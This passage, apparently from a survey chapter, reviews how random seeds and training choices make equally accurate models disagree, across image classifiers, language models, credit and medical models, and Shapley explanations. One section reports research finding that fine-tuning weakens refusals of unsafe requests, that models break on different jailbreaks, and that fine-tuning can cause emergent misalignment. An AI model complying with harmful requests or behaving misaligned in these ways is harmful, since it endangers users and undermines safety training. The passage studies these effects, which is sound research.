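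They also object that the method is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on a new population requires the correct answers for that population, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the criticism.

The objection weakens the explanation more than the observation. In the same experiments, Kirsch and Gal found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration worsened. Jiang and colleagues had also trained networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks already trained on ImageNet, the equality held roughly in most cases. It failed when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when those trained on sketches were tested on photographs. A hospital can't tell in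 advance whether the equality will hold for its new scans.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

The results so far concern average performance, mostly on data like the training data. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not test. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to look for differences between runs that do not show up in ordinary accuracy. They reasoned that if the training data cause every good model to have a certain flaw, all the runs should fail in the same way, whereas if the runs fail to different degrees, the data do not determine that behaviour.

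They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with identical settings and different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruption and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

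| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s had almost identical ordinary accuracy, but their accuracy on pixelated images ranged from about 15% to 25% (two standard deviations either side of the mean). A network's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images. Networks that did well on one kind of corruption did not reliably do well on another, so no seed was robust in general.

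On ObjectNet the differences were smaller, so D'Amour and colleagues checked whether they could be due to chance. They compared the variation in accuracy with what would occur if the mistakes were distributed at random among the networks. Variation as large as that among the ResNet-50s would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 20% on ordinary ImageNet. The ImageNet differences could therefore easily be noise, as Jordan's results would suggest.

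The seed explains only a small part of the failure on corrupted images. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the differences between runs, so every seed produced a network that handles pixelation badly. D'Amour and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that seeds affect robustness, but not the claim that a lucky seed would have solved the problem.

Disagreement between networks can also greatly underestimate their error rate. Pairs of BiT networks disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary ImageNet images, but their error rate was 13.8%. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 25.3% and were wrong on 48.0%. The BiT networks may have shared so many mistakes because they all started from the same pretrained weights. But the ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary images and were wrong on 24.1%, even though they had no common starting point.

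### Cameras, genes and sentences

In the same work, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers tested them on images from a type of camera that did not appear in the training data and measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between networks on these images than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and a smaller test set produces more variation by itself, but a statistical test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain the difference.

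Two of the ten networks predicted probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well for the four familiar camera types, but on the new camera their probabilities related to actual disease in clearly different ways. A clinic choosing between them using its existing images would not have seen this difference.

Some apparent differences between runs may be noise. Ten networks that classify skin conditions differed in accuracy on two of the skin types in the test set. For one type, D'Amour and colleagues found that the networks' accuracy often varied as much on random groups of test cases of the same size. For the other, chance was a less likely explanation (p = 0.03), but they describe this result as exploratory.

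The 1,000 genetic risk scores described in the first section show the same problem without neural networks or random seeds. The scores differed in which genetic variant represented each cluster. The set of variants chosen by a standard tool did slightly better than most on British participants, but no better than the others on "non-British" participants.

Language models provided an early example in 2019, when McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned many copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed about equally well on the standard test but very differently on a test of syntax. A question on such a test might be whether "the nurse thanked the pilot" implies "the pilot thanked the nurse". Because the sentences contain the same words, a model that relies on shared vocabulary will wrongly answer yes, while one that uses word order can answer correctly. The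 standard test cannot distinguish these two kinds of model if shared vocabulary usually predicts the right answer in its examples.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated this finding and looked for another shortcut, the association between gender and occupation. They fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

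A recent experiment with artificial data found an even wider gap between standard and unfamiliar tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers whose losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that do not

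Jordan's results and the stress tests are compatible, and a formula that Jordan proves shows why:

variance of true accuracy = average covariance between a run's mistakes on two randomly drawn cases.

The covariance between errors on two test cases is positive if a network that gets one case wrong is more likely than other networks to get the other wrong too. It is zero if mistakes on different cases are unrelated. Each network then gets a different, random-looking set of cases wrong, and on a large enough test they all reach the same accuracy.

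Suppose that some networks rely on colour and others on shape, and that both cues work equally well on ordinary photographs. On line drawings, the networks that rely on colour would fail in correlated ways, so testing on more drawings would make the difference between the two kinds of network clearer.

Jordan found this pattern in 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.071 on a newer collection intended to match them. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on a set of artistic renderings, and 0.257 on sketches. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ in accuracy on sketches by more than a point on average. The networks that did better on sketches also tended to do better on the artistic renderings, many of which look like sketches, but they did no better on ObjectNet.

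Jordan does not establish the cause, but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). They analysed logistic regression and found that its predictions depend more on the starting weights when new inputs have features that the training data lack. The two-weight model described earlier behaves similarly if its two inputs are always equal in training, because its starting weights then affect predictions only for new cases in which the inputs differ.

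Even unrelated mistakes matter to the individuals they affect. About 36% of Jordan's networks got one test image right and 64% got it wrong, and testing on more images would not settle whether a new network will get it right. If the image were a patient's scan, the seed could determine the diagnosis, even though every network had practically the same accuracy. The mistakes cancel in the average because one patient's wrong result offsets another's right one.

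Evidence from image classification suggests that we can't dismiss disagreement between models as a reflection of ambiguity that people also see in the images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared the predictions of eight pretrained vision models with labels from many human annotators. On a version of CIFAR-10 with such labels, 50.4% of images had more than one valid label according to the annotators, while the models converged on one. Disagreement among the models was only weakly related to disagreement among people. The models differed in design as well as in training, so the result may not carry over exactly to models that differ only in their random seed.

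### Newer vision models

Many vision models now begin with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels. For some of these methods, the seed affects even ordinary accuracy. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports three training runs for each of several methods, all with a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. After pretraining, the researchers kept each network fixed and trained a classifier on its outputs to recognise ImageNet classes. Average accuracy was 43.2% for a method called MAE, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 51.5% for another, I-JEPA, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

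Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but 2.9 points is about 25 times the variation in test scores among Jordan's ResNet-18s on ordinary ImageNet images. Random selection of test images is unlikely to produce so large a difference. Jordan's conclusion that all seeds are about equally good therefore holds for the standard supervised training Jordan studied, but developers using newer methods need to check it again.

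Seeds can also affect properties other than accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten four-layer ResNets on handwritten digits, all with about 99.5% accuracy. For 100 images per network, they ran a program that tries to prove that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the network's answer. At one such size, it proved this for 54.3% of images on average. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

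Le and Cao repeated Jordan's test with two halves of 50 images and got the opposite result. Networks with many successful proofs on one half also had many on the other, so the difference between seeds was real. The correlation was much weaker on photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task was to detect frost. The program also stopped analysing an image after five minutes, so some networks may have scored badly because they were harder to analyse rather than less robust. These networks are far smaller than those used in practice, and it is unclear whether large ones vary as much.

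In recent medical-imaging results, the amount of variation between seeds depends on the model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four pretrained networks for chest X-rays, each fine-tuned with three additional seeds. The standard deviation of average AUC was at most 0.001 for two of them, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's average AUC over the new seeds was 0.579, compared with 0.616 for the original seed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the original run had made CheXWorld look considerably more useful than it usually was. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers should include variation of this kind when they claim that one medical-imaging model beats another, which means they need more evidence.

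The two most stable X-ray networks may still give the same patient different results when trained with different seeds. Their AUC barely changed between seeds, but AUC, like accuracy, is an average over many patients. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks for 128 passes with different seeds. Paired networks disagreed on 5.19% of images, even though long training had made their true accuracy almost identical.

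## Do large language models show the same disagreement?

Most of the networks discussed so far sort images or people into classes. A large language model instead writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its answers can vary even without retraining.

One model can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that at a temperature of 1, changing only the sampling seed changed whether a model refused a request for 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At zero, this still happened for 5% to 12% of prompts, probably because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic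 and errors by the program that labelled the answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the scores of single models on mathematics tests also varied, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 sampling seeds. The variation was greatest on tests with only 30 or 40 questions.

A model may also answer differently when someone rewords the question. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that rewording can change scores on safety tests. But sampling and rewording leave the weights unchanged, so the differences they cause are not model multiplicity, which requires at least two models.

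When two models answer at random, a short calculation separates the difference between them from the sampling. Suppose one refuses a request with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂. Two answers from the first model conflict with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and likewise for the second. One answer from each model conflicts with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average conflict within the models from the conflict between them leaves

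(p₁ − p₂)².

If both models refuse half the time, their answers conflict half the time, but none of that conflict comes from a difference between them because they behave identically. If one refuses 90% of the time and the other 50%, their answers still conflict half the time, but 16 of those 50 percentage points come from the difference between the models.

### Repeating the pretraining

Developers first train a language model on a large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They then tested how well the models could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points. But the models differed greatly in how closely their choice of male or female pronouns for an occupation followed the actual share of women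 in it, with correlations from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining run.

A researcher with only one BERT could therefore mistake a quirk of that copy for a property of the training method. To test a remedy for the bias, Sellam and colleagues continued training all 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. They also pretrained 25 new models entirely on swapped text, and these averaged 0.19. The difference between 0.26 and 0.19 was statistically significant when they accounted only for the limited number of seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also accounted for the test having only 60 occupations (p = 0.13).

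The later *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had suddenly jumped.

The models' individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

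κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. With a chance rate of 25%, that means the same answer on 62.5% of questions. Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, when the models were just beginning to do better than guess.

These models are weak by current standards and make many mistakes, so they can disagree on many inputs. Van der Wal and colleagues also suspect that much of the variation they saw in gender bias came from unreliable tests. Unreliable tests may have affected the BERT results too, although a large part of the variation there came from the pretraining seed.

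Larger language models seem to agree more, as wide image classifiers do. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that separately trained models give to each next token. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never reconverged. Agreement was more reliable for common words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare words and those that carry most of a sentence's content.

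### Skills that only some runs learn

Some differences between runs are closer to all or nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

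The researchers found similar groups in larger models, but did not repeat the whole pretraining. They took the pretrained half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, replaced its last layers with random weights and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10% there were two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. At over 20%, all 80 models were in the upper group. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably reached the upper group with only 10% questions.

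An average over seeds can hide such groups. If a share s of runs learn the skill and score m₁ on average, while the rest score m₀, then

average score = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀.

Suppose half the runs score 30% and half score zero. The average is 15%, a score that no run gets. If larger models are more likely to learn the skill, so that the share of runs that learn it rises from 10% to 90%, the average climbs smoothly from 3% to 27%, even though each model still belongs to one group or the other. A developer who trains one model at each size may instead see a sudden jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue that this explains some of the abrupt gains in ability reported as language models grow. The groups remained when the researchers measured loss, which changes continuously, so marking answers simply right or wrong did not create them.

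Many other skills vary little between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds for each of 96 training set-ups on 34 points of grammar, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02. The few points of grammar with larger gaps tended to be ones the models had not fully learned, which fits the idea that seeds matter most when a model can only just learn a skill. However, a comparison of three seeds can easily miss occasional failures. If one run in five fails to learn a skill, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed.

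### Fine-tuning the same model many times

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it more often. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model 40 times to detect toxic comments, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. They kept 35 models whose error was close to that of a published model. At least two of the 35 classified the same comment differently for 34.2% of the test comments, while the average pair disagreed on 8.3%. Among 16 copies of a second model, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

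As with the Catalan risk scores, usually only a small minority of models differed from the rest. Among the contested comments in the first experiment, the typical split was about 86% to 14%. The models disagreed more often about comments on LGBTQ topics than about those tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. They also disagreed about some comments that all the human annotators had labelled the same way, so ambiguous language cannot explain all of the disagreement.

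The copies still shared most of their mistakes. On one deliberately difficult collection, the published model classified only 58% of comments correctly. If the fine-tuned copies were about as accurate and their predictions were calibrated across runs, two of them would disagree on about 42% of comments, but the actual figure was 8.4%. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains much of the overlap.

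Language models can also make predictions from tables of data. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) turned each row into short sentences that give the name and value of every column. They then fine-tuned 40 copies of the language model T0 for each task, using 64, 128 or 512 examples. On German credit records with 512 examples, the models were 72% accurate on average. They gave conflicting predictions for 23% of applicants, and the average pair of models disagreed on 7%. As the number of examples increased from 64 to 512, the share of cases with conflicting predictions fell from 19% to 8% on a car dataset but rose from 6% to 18% on a heart disease dataset.

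### Estimating consistency from one model

Training 40 copies takes a lot of compute, so Hamman and colleagues looked for a way to tell from a single model which predictions would stay the same after retraining. A model's confidence was often a poor guide. When they plotted the predictions of fine-tuned models on simple two-dimensional data, they found stray patches of the wrong class even where the models should have been confident, and the patches appeared in different places when the random seed changed.

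Their measure, local stability, checks whether the model is also confident about slightly altered versions of a case. A language model converts its input into lists of numbers called embeddings. The method adds small random changes to the embedding of a case x to produce k nearby points, x₁ to xₖ. If f is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for x, then

S(x) = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|.

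Suppose the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, and three nearby points get 90%, 80% and 40%. Their average is 70% and their average distance from the original prediction is 20 points, so S is 0.5. If the nearby points had instead got 88%, 90% and 92%, S would be about 0.89.

Hamman and colleagues prove that a high score offers some protection. Under assumptions about how fine-tuned models vary, including that they are correct on average around a "target" model, the target's probability for the same class is at least S(x) − ε with a probability of at least

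1 − exp(−kε²/32).

This holds only when ε is large enough to cover the typical differences between the models. The experiments used k = 30 nearby points, which makes the guarantee very weak, with a probability of only 21% even at a margin of ε = 0.5. A 95% guarantee with a margin of 0.1 would require about 9,600 nearby points. The guarantee also applies to the target, and any one retrained model may still differ from that target.

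The case for the method therefore rests on its test results. On American income data, the rank correlation between stability and pairwise disagreement had an absolute value of 0.96, compared with 0.62 for confidence. Training one model and computing its stability scores took 24 minutes, while training and running 100 models took over nine hours. On the German credit data, however, stability did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.54 against 0.57.

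Hamman and colleagues also report that 20% of predictions in a hospital dataset were confident but unstable. That figure should be treated with caution because the same breakdown puts 22% of predictions in a group with confidence below 0.75 and stability above 0.75, even though the formula can never give a stability score higher than the model's confidence.

### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers train many language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this tendency even when the new data are harmless. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on ordinary questions and answers. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model complied with.

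Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, regardless of the seed, but the seed affected how much. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. The answers in this comparison were partly random, but with 440 requests that randomness alone would give a standard deviation of at most about two percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the largest of many gaps will tend to overstate the usual difference.

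The seed also had a modest effect in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which compares two seeds for several ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Refusal rates differed between seeds by up to 4 percentage points for requests the models should refuse and up to 8 for harmless ones. Changing the training data had much larger effects. A single run may therefore be enough to detect a large effect of the data, but not to rank two methods that differ by a few points. The error margins researchers usually report do not cover this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, in a different fine-tuning project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual margin.

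Models from separate pretraining runs can also differ in safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave many small models the same kind of safety training and found that the unsafe prompts each model refused depended much more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

There is less direct evidence about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. If training runs with similar loss could produce very different levels of harm, changing the training schedule might reveal some that are much safer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried this and found no strong examples of better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive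 to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Total scores may also hide differences in the kind of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Because the comparison was between different models and datasets, it doesn't show whether changing only the seed would produce such differences.

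### Different companies, the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even though their data, design and training usually differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which has more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

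These results are compatible with substantial predictive multiplicity, because Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models get wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, ten of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to six of those ten. They agree on 60% of the questions they both miss, but they still give different answers to 24 of the 100. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports both shared errors and disagreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so most questions that some models missed were ones that others got right.

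Models with shared origins could make the same mistakes. If two companies train on the same web pages, both models may learn the same false claim. If they fine-tune the same base model, both may inherit its errors, as the toxicity classifiers probably did. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or base architecture. Ganesh and colleagues point out that conventional choices, such as a popular network design, can also make separately built models behave alike.

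Shared origins explain only part of the agreement, since Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One possible reason is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, so more of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it compared got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

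Shared errors matter when many organisations use language models for similar decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

### Models that nobody trains twice

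Measuring how much the seed matters requires repeating the same pretraining with different seeds, because models from different companies differ in too many other ways. Such repetition is rarely affordable for large models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes an unusually large experiment of this kind, in which ten models with seven billion parameters each were trained identically except for their starting weights. According to van der Wal and colleagues, these models have not been released.

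Results from smaller models give conflicting hints about how much runs of the largest models would differ. Next-token predictions converge more as models grow, and a larger Qwen model reliably learned a format that a smaller one often missed. Both results suggest that two runs of a very large model would agree more than two runs of a small one. But seeds differed most in skills that a model could only just learn, and larger models also have such skills, on harder tasks. If only some runs of a leading model would acquire a certain skill or harmful tendency, its developer could not discover this from the single run it has.

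## What does an explanation of one model tell us?

An explanation can correctly describe how a model makes predictions without correctly describing what causes the outcome. Suppose that how much borrowers repay depends on their income and on chance, but not on their savings. People with high incomes also tend to have high savings, so a lender's model can predict repayment quite well from savings alone. This model relies on savings even though savings do not affect repayment. If a borrower inherited money while their income stayed the same, the model would predict a higher repayment, but the inheritance would not change how much they repaid.

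For example, suppose that income and savings, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, have a correlation of 0.95. Repayment, in suitable units, equals income plus random noise with a variance of 1. A model that predicts repayment from income alone has a mean squared error of 1, and one that uses savings alone has an error of 1.1. A third model, which doubles income and subtracts savings, also has an error of 1.1. With a tolerance of 10%, all three are in the Rashomon set, but only the first matches the process that generated the data.

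Marx et al. (2022) warn in *But Are You Sure?* that explaining a single model may reveal little about the process it approximates. Breiman made this objection to interpreting regression coefficients, and it applies equally to the newer explanation tools that researchers already use to study materials and genes.

### Dividing up a prediction

Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for one prediction. A popular version uses Shapley values, which compare the applicant with a reference, such as the average applicant. Starting from the reference, one switches features to the applicant's own values and records how much each switch changes the prediction. The change may depend on which features have already switched, so the Shapley value averages over all the possibilities. With M features, the value for feature k is

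φₖ = (1/M) × Σ_S [f(S and k) − f(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|).

The sum covers every subset S of the other features, f(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have the applicant's values, and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. For a linear model, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

The table applies this to a borrower who is one standard deviation above average in both income and savings.

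| Model | Error | Prediction | Share due to income | Share due to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Savings | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 × income − savings | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Each of the three attributions accurately describes its model. The models' predictions are identical, but the borrower's savings have no effect in the first model, help in the second and hurt in the third.

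### The range of reliance

Fisher and colleagues proposed studying a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set. They first define it for a single model. Scrambling a feature means giving each person the value of someone else chosen at random, while leaving everything else unchanged. This destroys the feature's connection with the outcome, so a model that depends on the feature will make larger errors:

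model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / error with the original data.

Scrambling income triples the income model's error from 1 to 3, so its reliance on income is 3. The savings model doesn't use income, so its reliance is 1. Scrambling income raises the error of the model that doubles income and subtracts savings from 1.1 to 8.9, so its reliance is about 8.1.

Model class reliance is the range of reliance on a variable across all models in the Rashomon set. For linear models in this example, it runs from about 1 to 8.1 for income and from about 1 to 2.7 for savings. An analyst therefore can't tell from the data whether a good model needs either one. If income and savings were uncorrelated, the range for income would run only from 2.2 to 3.4, and reliance on savings would be exactly 1 for every model. The analyst could then conclude that good linear models need income and gain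 nothing from savings.

If the upper end of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, so a developer can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model depends on the feature. A wide range that starts near 1 shows only that some good model can do without the feature, though it is easy to misread as evidence that the feature is unimportant.

Separate ranges also don't show how features substitute for each other. Both ranges above start at about 1, so a good model can nearly ignore either income or savings, but a model that ignored both would have an error of 2, far outside the tolerance. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, therefore record each good model's reliance on all the features together. Here, that would show that good models with little reliance on income rely heavily on savings.

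Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, whose formula is proprietary. They used records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to build models that predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They measured a model's reliance on a set of features by how much scrambling those features raised its error. Among models within about 10% of the reference model's error, scrambling race and sex together raised error by 0% to 56%. Scrambling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony together raised it by 77% to 261%.

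These figures describe COMPAS only if the researchers' class of models includes a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. A model that relies little on recorded race may also still use other features as proxies for it. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions can be such a proxy where arrest rates differ between racial groups.

Fisher and colleagues simulated data from known processes and used linear models to build 95% confidence intervals for model class reliance. The intervals included the true process's reliance often enough when the process was linear or moderately curved, but not when it was so strongly curved that linear models were too simple to capture it. More data generally made such failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

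When features are correlated, scrambling one of them creates unlikely borrowers, such as people with very high incomes and almost no savings. Scrambling income only among borrowers with the same savings avoids this, and gives a measure that Fisher and colleagues call conditional reliance. The income model's reliance then falls from 3 to about 1.2, because savings already carry most of the information in income. The 1.2 measures how much the model uses information that only income provides, whereas the 3 measures how much it uses income overall.

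Fisher and colleagues left open how to compute the exact range for neural networks. A pool of trained networks gives only a lower limit on the range's width, as it does for ambiguity.

### How often attributions change

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often a person's explanation would change if a lender or insurer switched between similar models. Their three datasets covered missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and drivers' insurance claims. For each, they trained 100 models that differed only in random seed. They also assembled a more varied set, the best 36 of 1,224 models, which included logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network with various settings. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people under every model.

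The table shows how often two models from the same set had different explanations for their predictions about the same person. The "top three" columns count cases where the models differed on which three features mattered most or on whether each raised or lowered the predicted risk. The "reversal" columns count cases where at least one feature in either model's top five raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

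| Dataset | Top three differ, seeds only | Top three differ, varied models | Reversal, seeds only | Reversal, varied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 9.3% | 54.9% |
| Loan delinquency | 35.6% | 59.9% | 10.4% | 29.0% |
| Insurance | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.6% | 23.6% |

The top-three figures partly reflect a strict test, which counts a difference even when two features of nearly equal importance swap third and fourth place. Reversals are more serious, because an applicant might learn that their existing lines of credit counted against them when a trivially different model would have counted the same lines in their favour. When only the seed varied, reversals were fairly uncommon, and rare on the insurance data. They were much more frequent when the developer's other choices varied too.

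Explanations also changed much more often than decisions. With the cutoff set to accept half the applicants, two models gave different decisions for 4% to 13% of applicants across the experiments. One reason is that an attribution depends on how the prediction changes around a case, as well as on its value there. Two models' prediction curves can cross at a point, where their predictions are equal, while one slopes up and the other down.

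For the same reason, agreement between models on a prediction is weak evidence that their explanations of it will agree. On the credit card and insurance data, Brunet and colleagues found almost no correlation between the uncertainty in a person's predicted risk and how consistently the models explained that prediction. On the loan data, explanations tended to be less consistent when uncertainty was greater, but the relationship was weak to moderate. They also proved that, in linear models with a penalty on large weights, stronger correlation between two features widens the range of weights that good models can give them, which makes reversals more likely.

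Apicella and colleagues isolated procedural multiplicity by comparing only networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They used four attribution methods and measured the overlap between the features that each pair of networks relied on most:

overlap = number of features in both top-k lists / k.

In the tabular data, explanations of shared predictions generally overlapped less between networks with different starting weights than between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. Different starting weights also caused the most disagreement about the predictions themselves. In the image data, the source of randomness mattered less. Including less accurate networks hardly changed the overlap on images, which suggests that a stricter accuracy standard would not make the explanations agree.

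Overlap is a coarse measure. Two lists that each contained a random 10% of the features would share 10% of their entries on average, so a low figure may be little better than chance. One of the tabular datasets has only 21 features, so its top 5% is a single feature and the overlap between two lists can only be 0% or 100%. Apicella and colleagues also caution that different attributions don't conclusively show different internal mechanisms, and that researchers have to examine the mechanisms directly.

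Conflicting attributions are a common finding. Ganesh and colleagues cite eight papers that report them, including one by Laberge and colleagues (2023), and point out that the conflicts could confuse clinicians who use a model to help with diagnosis.

### Disagreement that comes from the method

Two explanations of the same model can also conflict. Computing an exact Shapley value for one of 20 features requires predictions for more than 500,000 subsets of the other features, so software usually uses only a sample of them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, can give substantially different explanations when run repeatedly on the same person and model.

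An explanation also depends on the choice of reference, so two correct explanations of the same prediction can differ. Suppose a borrower in the income model has an income one standard deviation above average. Compared with the average applicant, the borrower's income raises the prediction by 1. Compared with an applicant whose income is 1.5 standard deviations above average, it lowers the prediction by 0.5.

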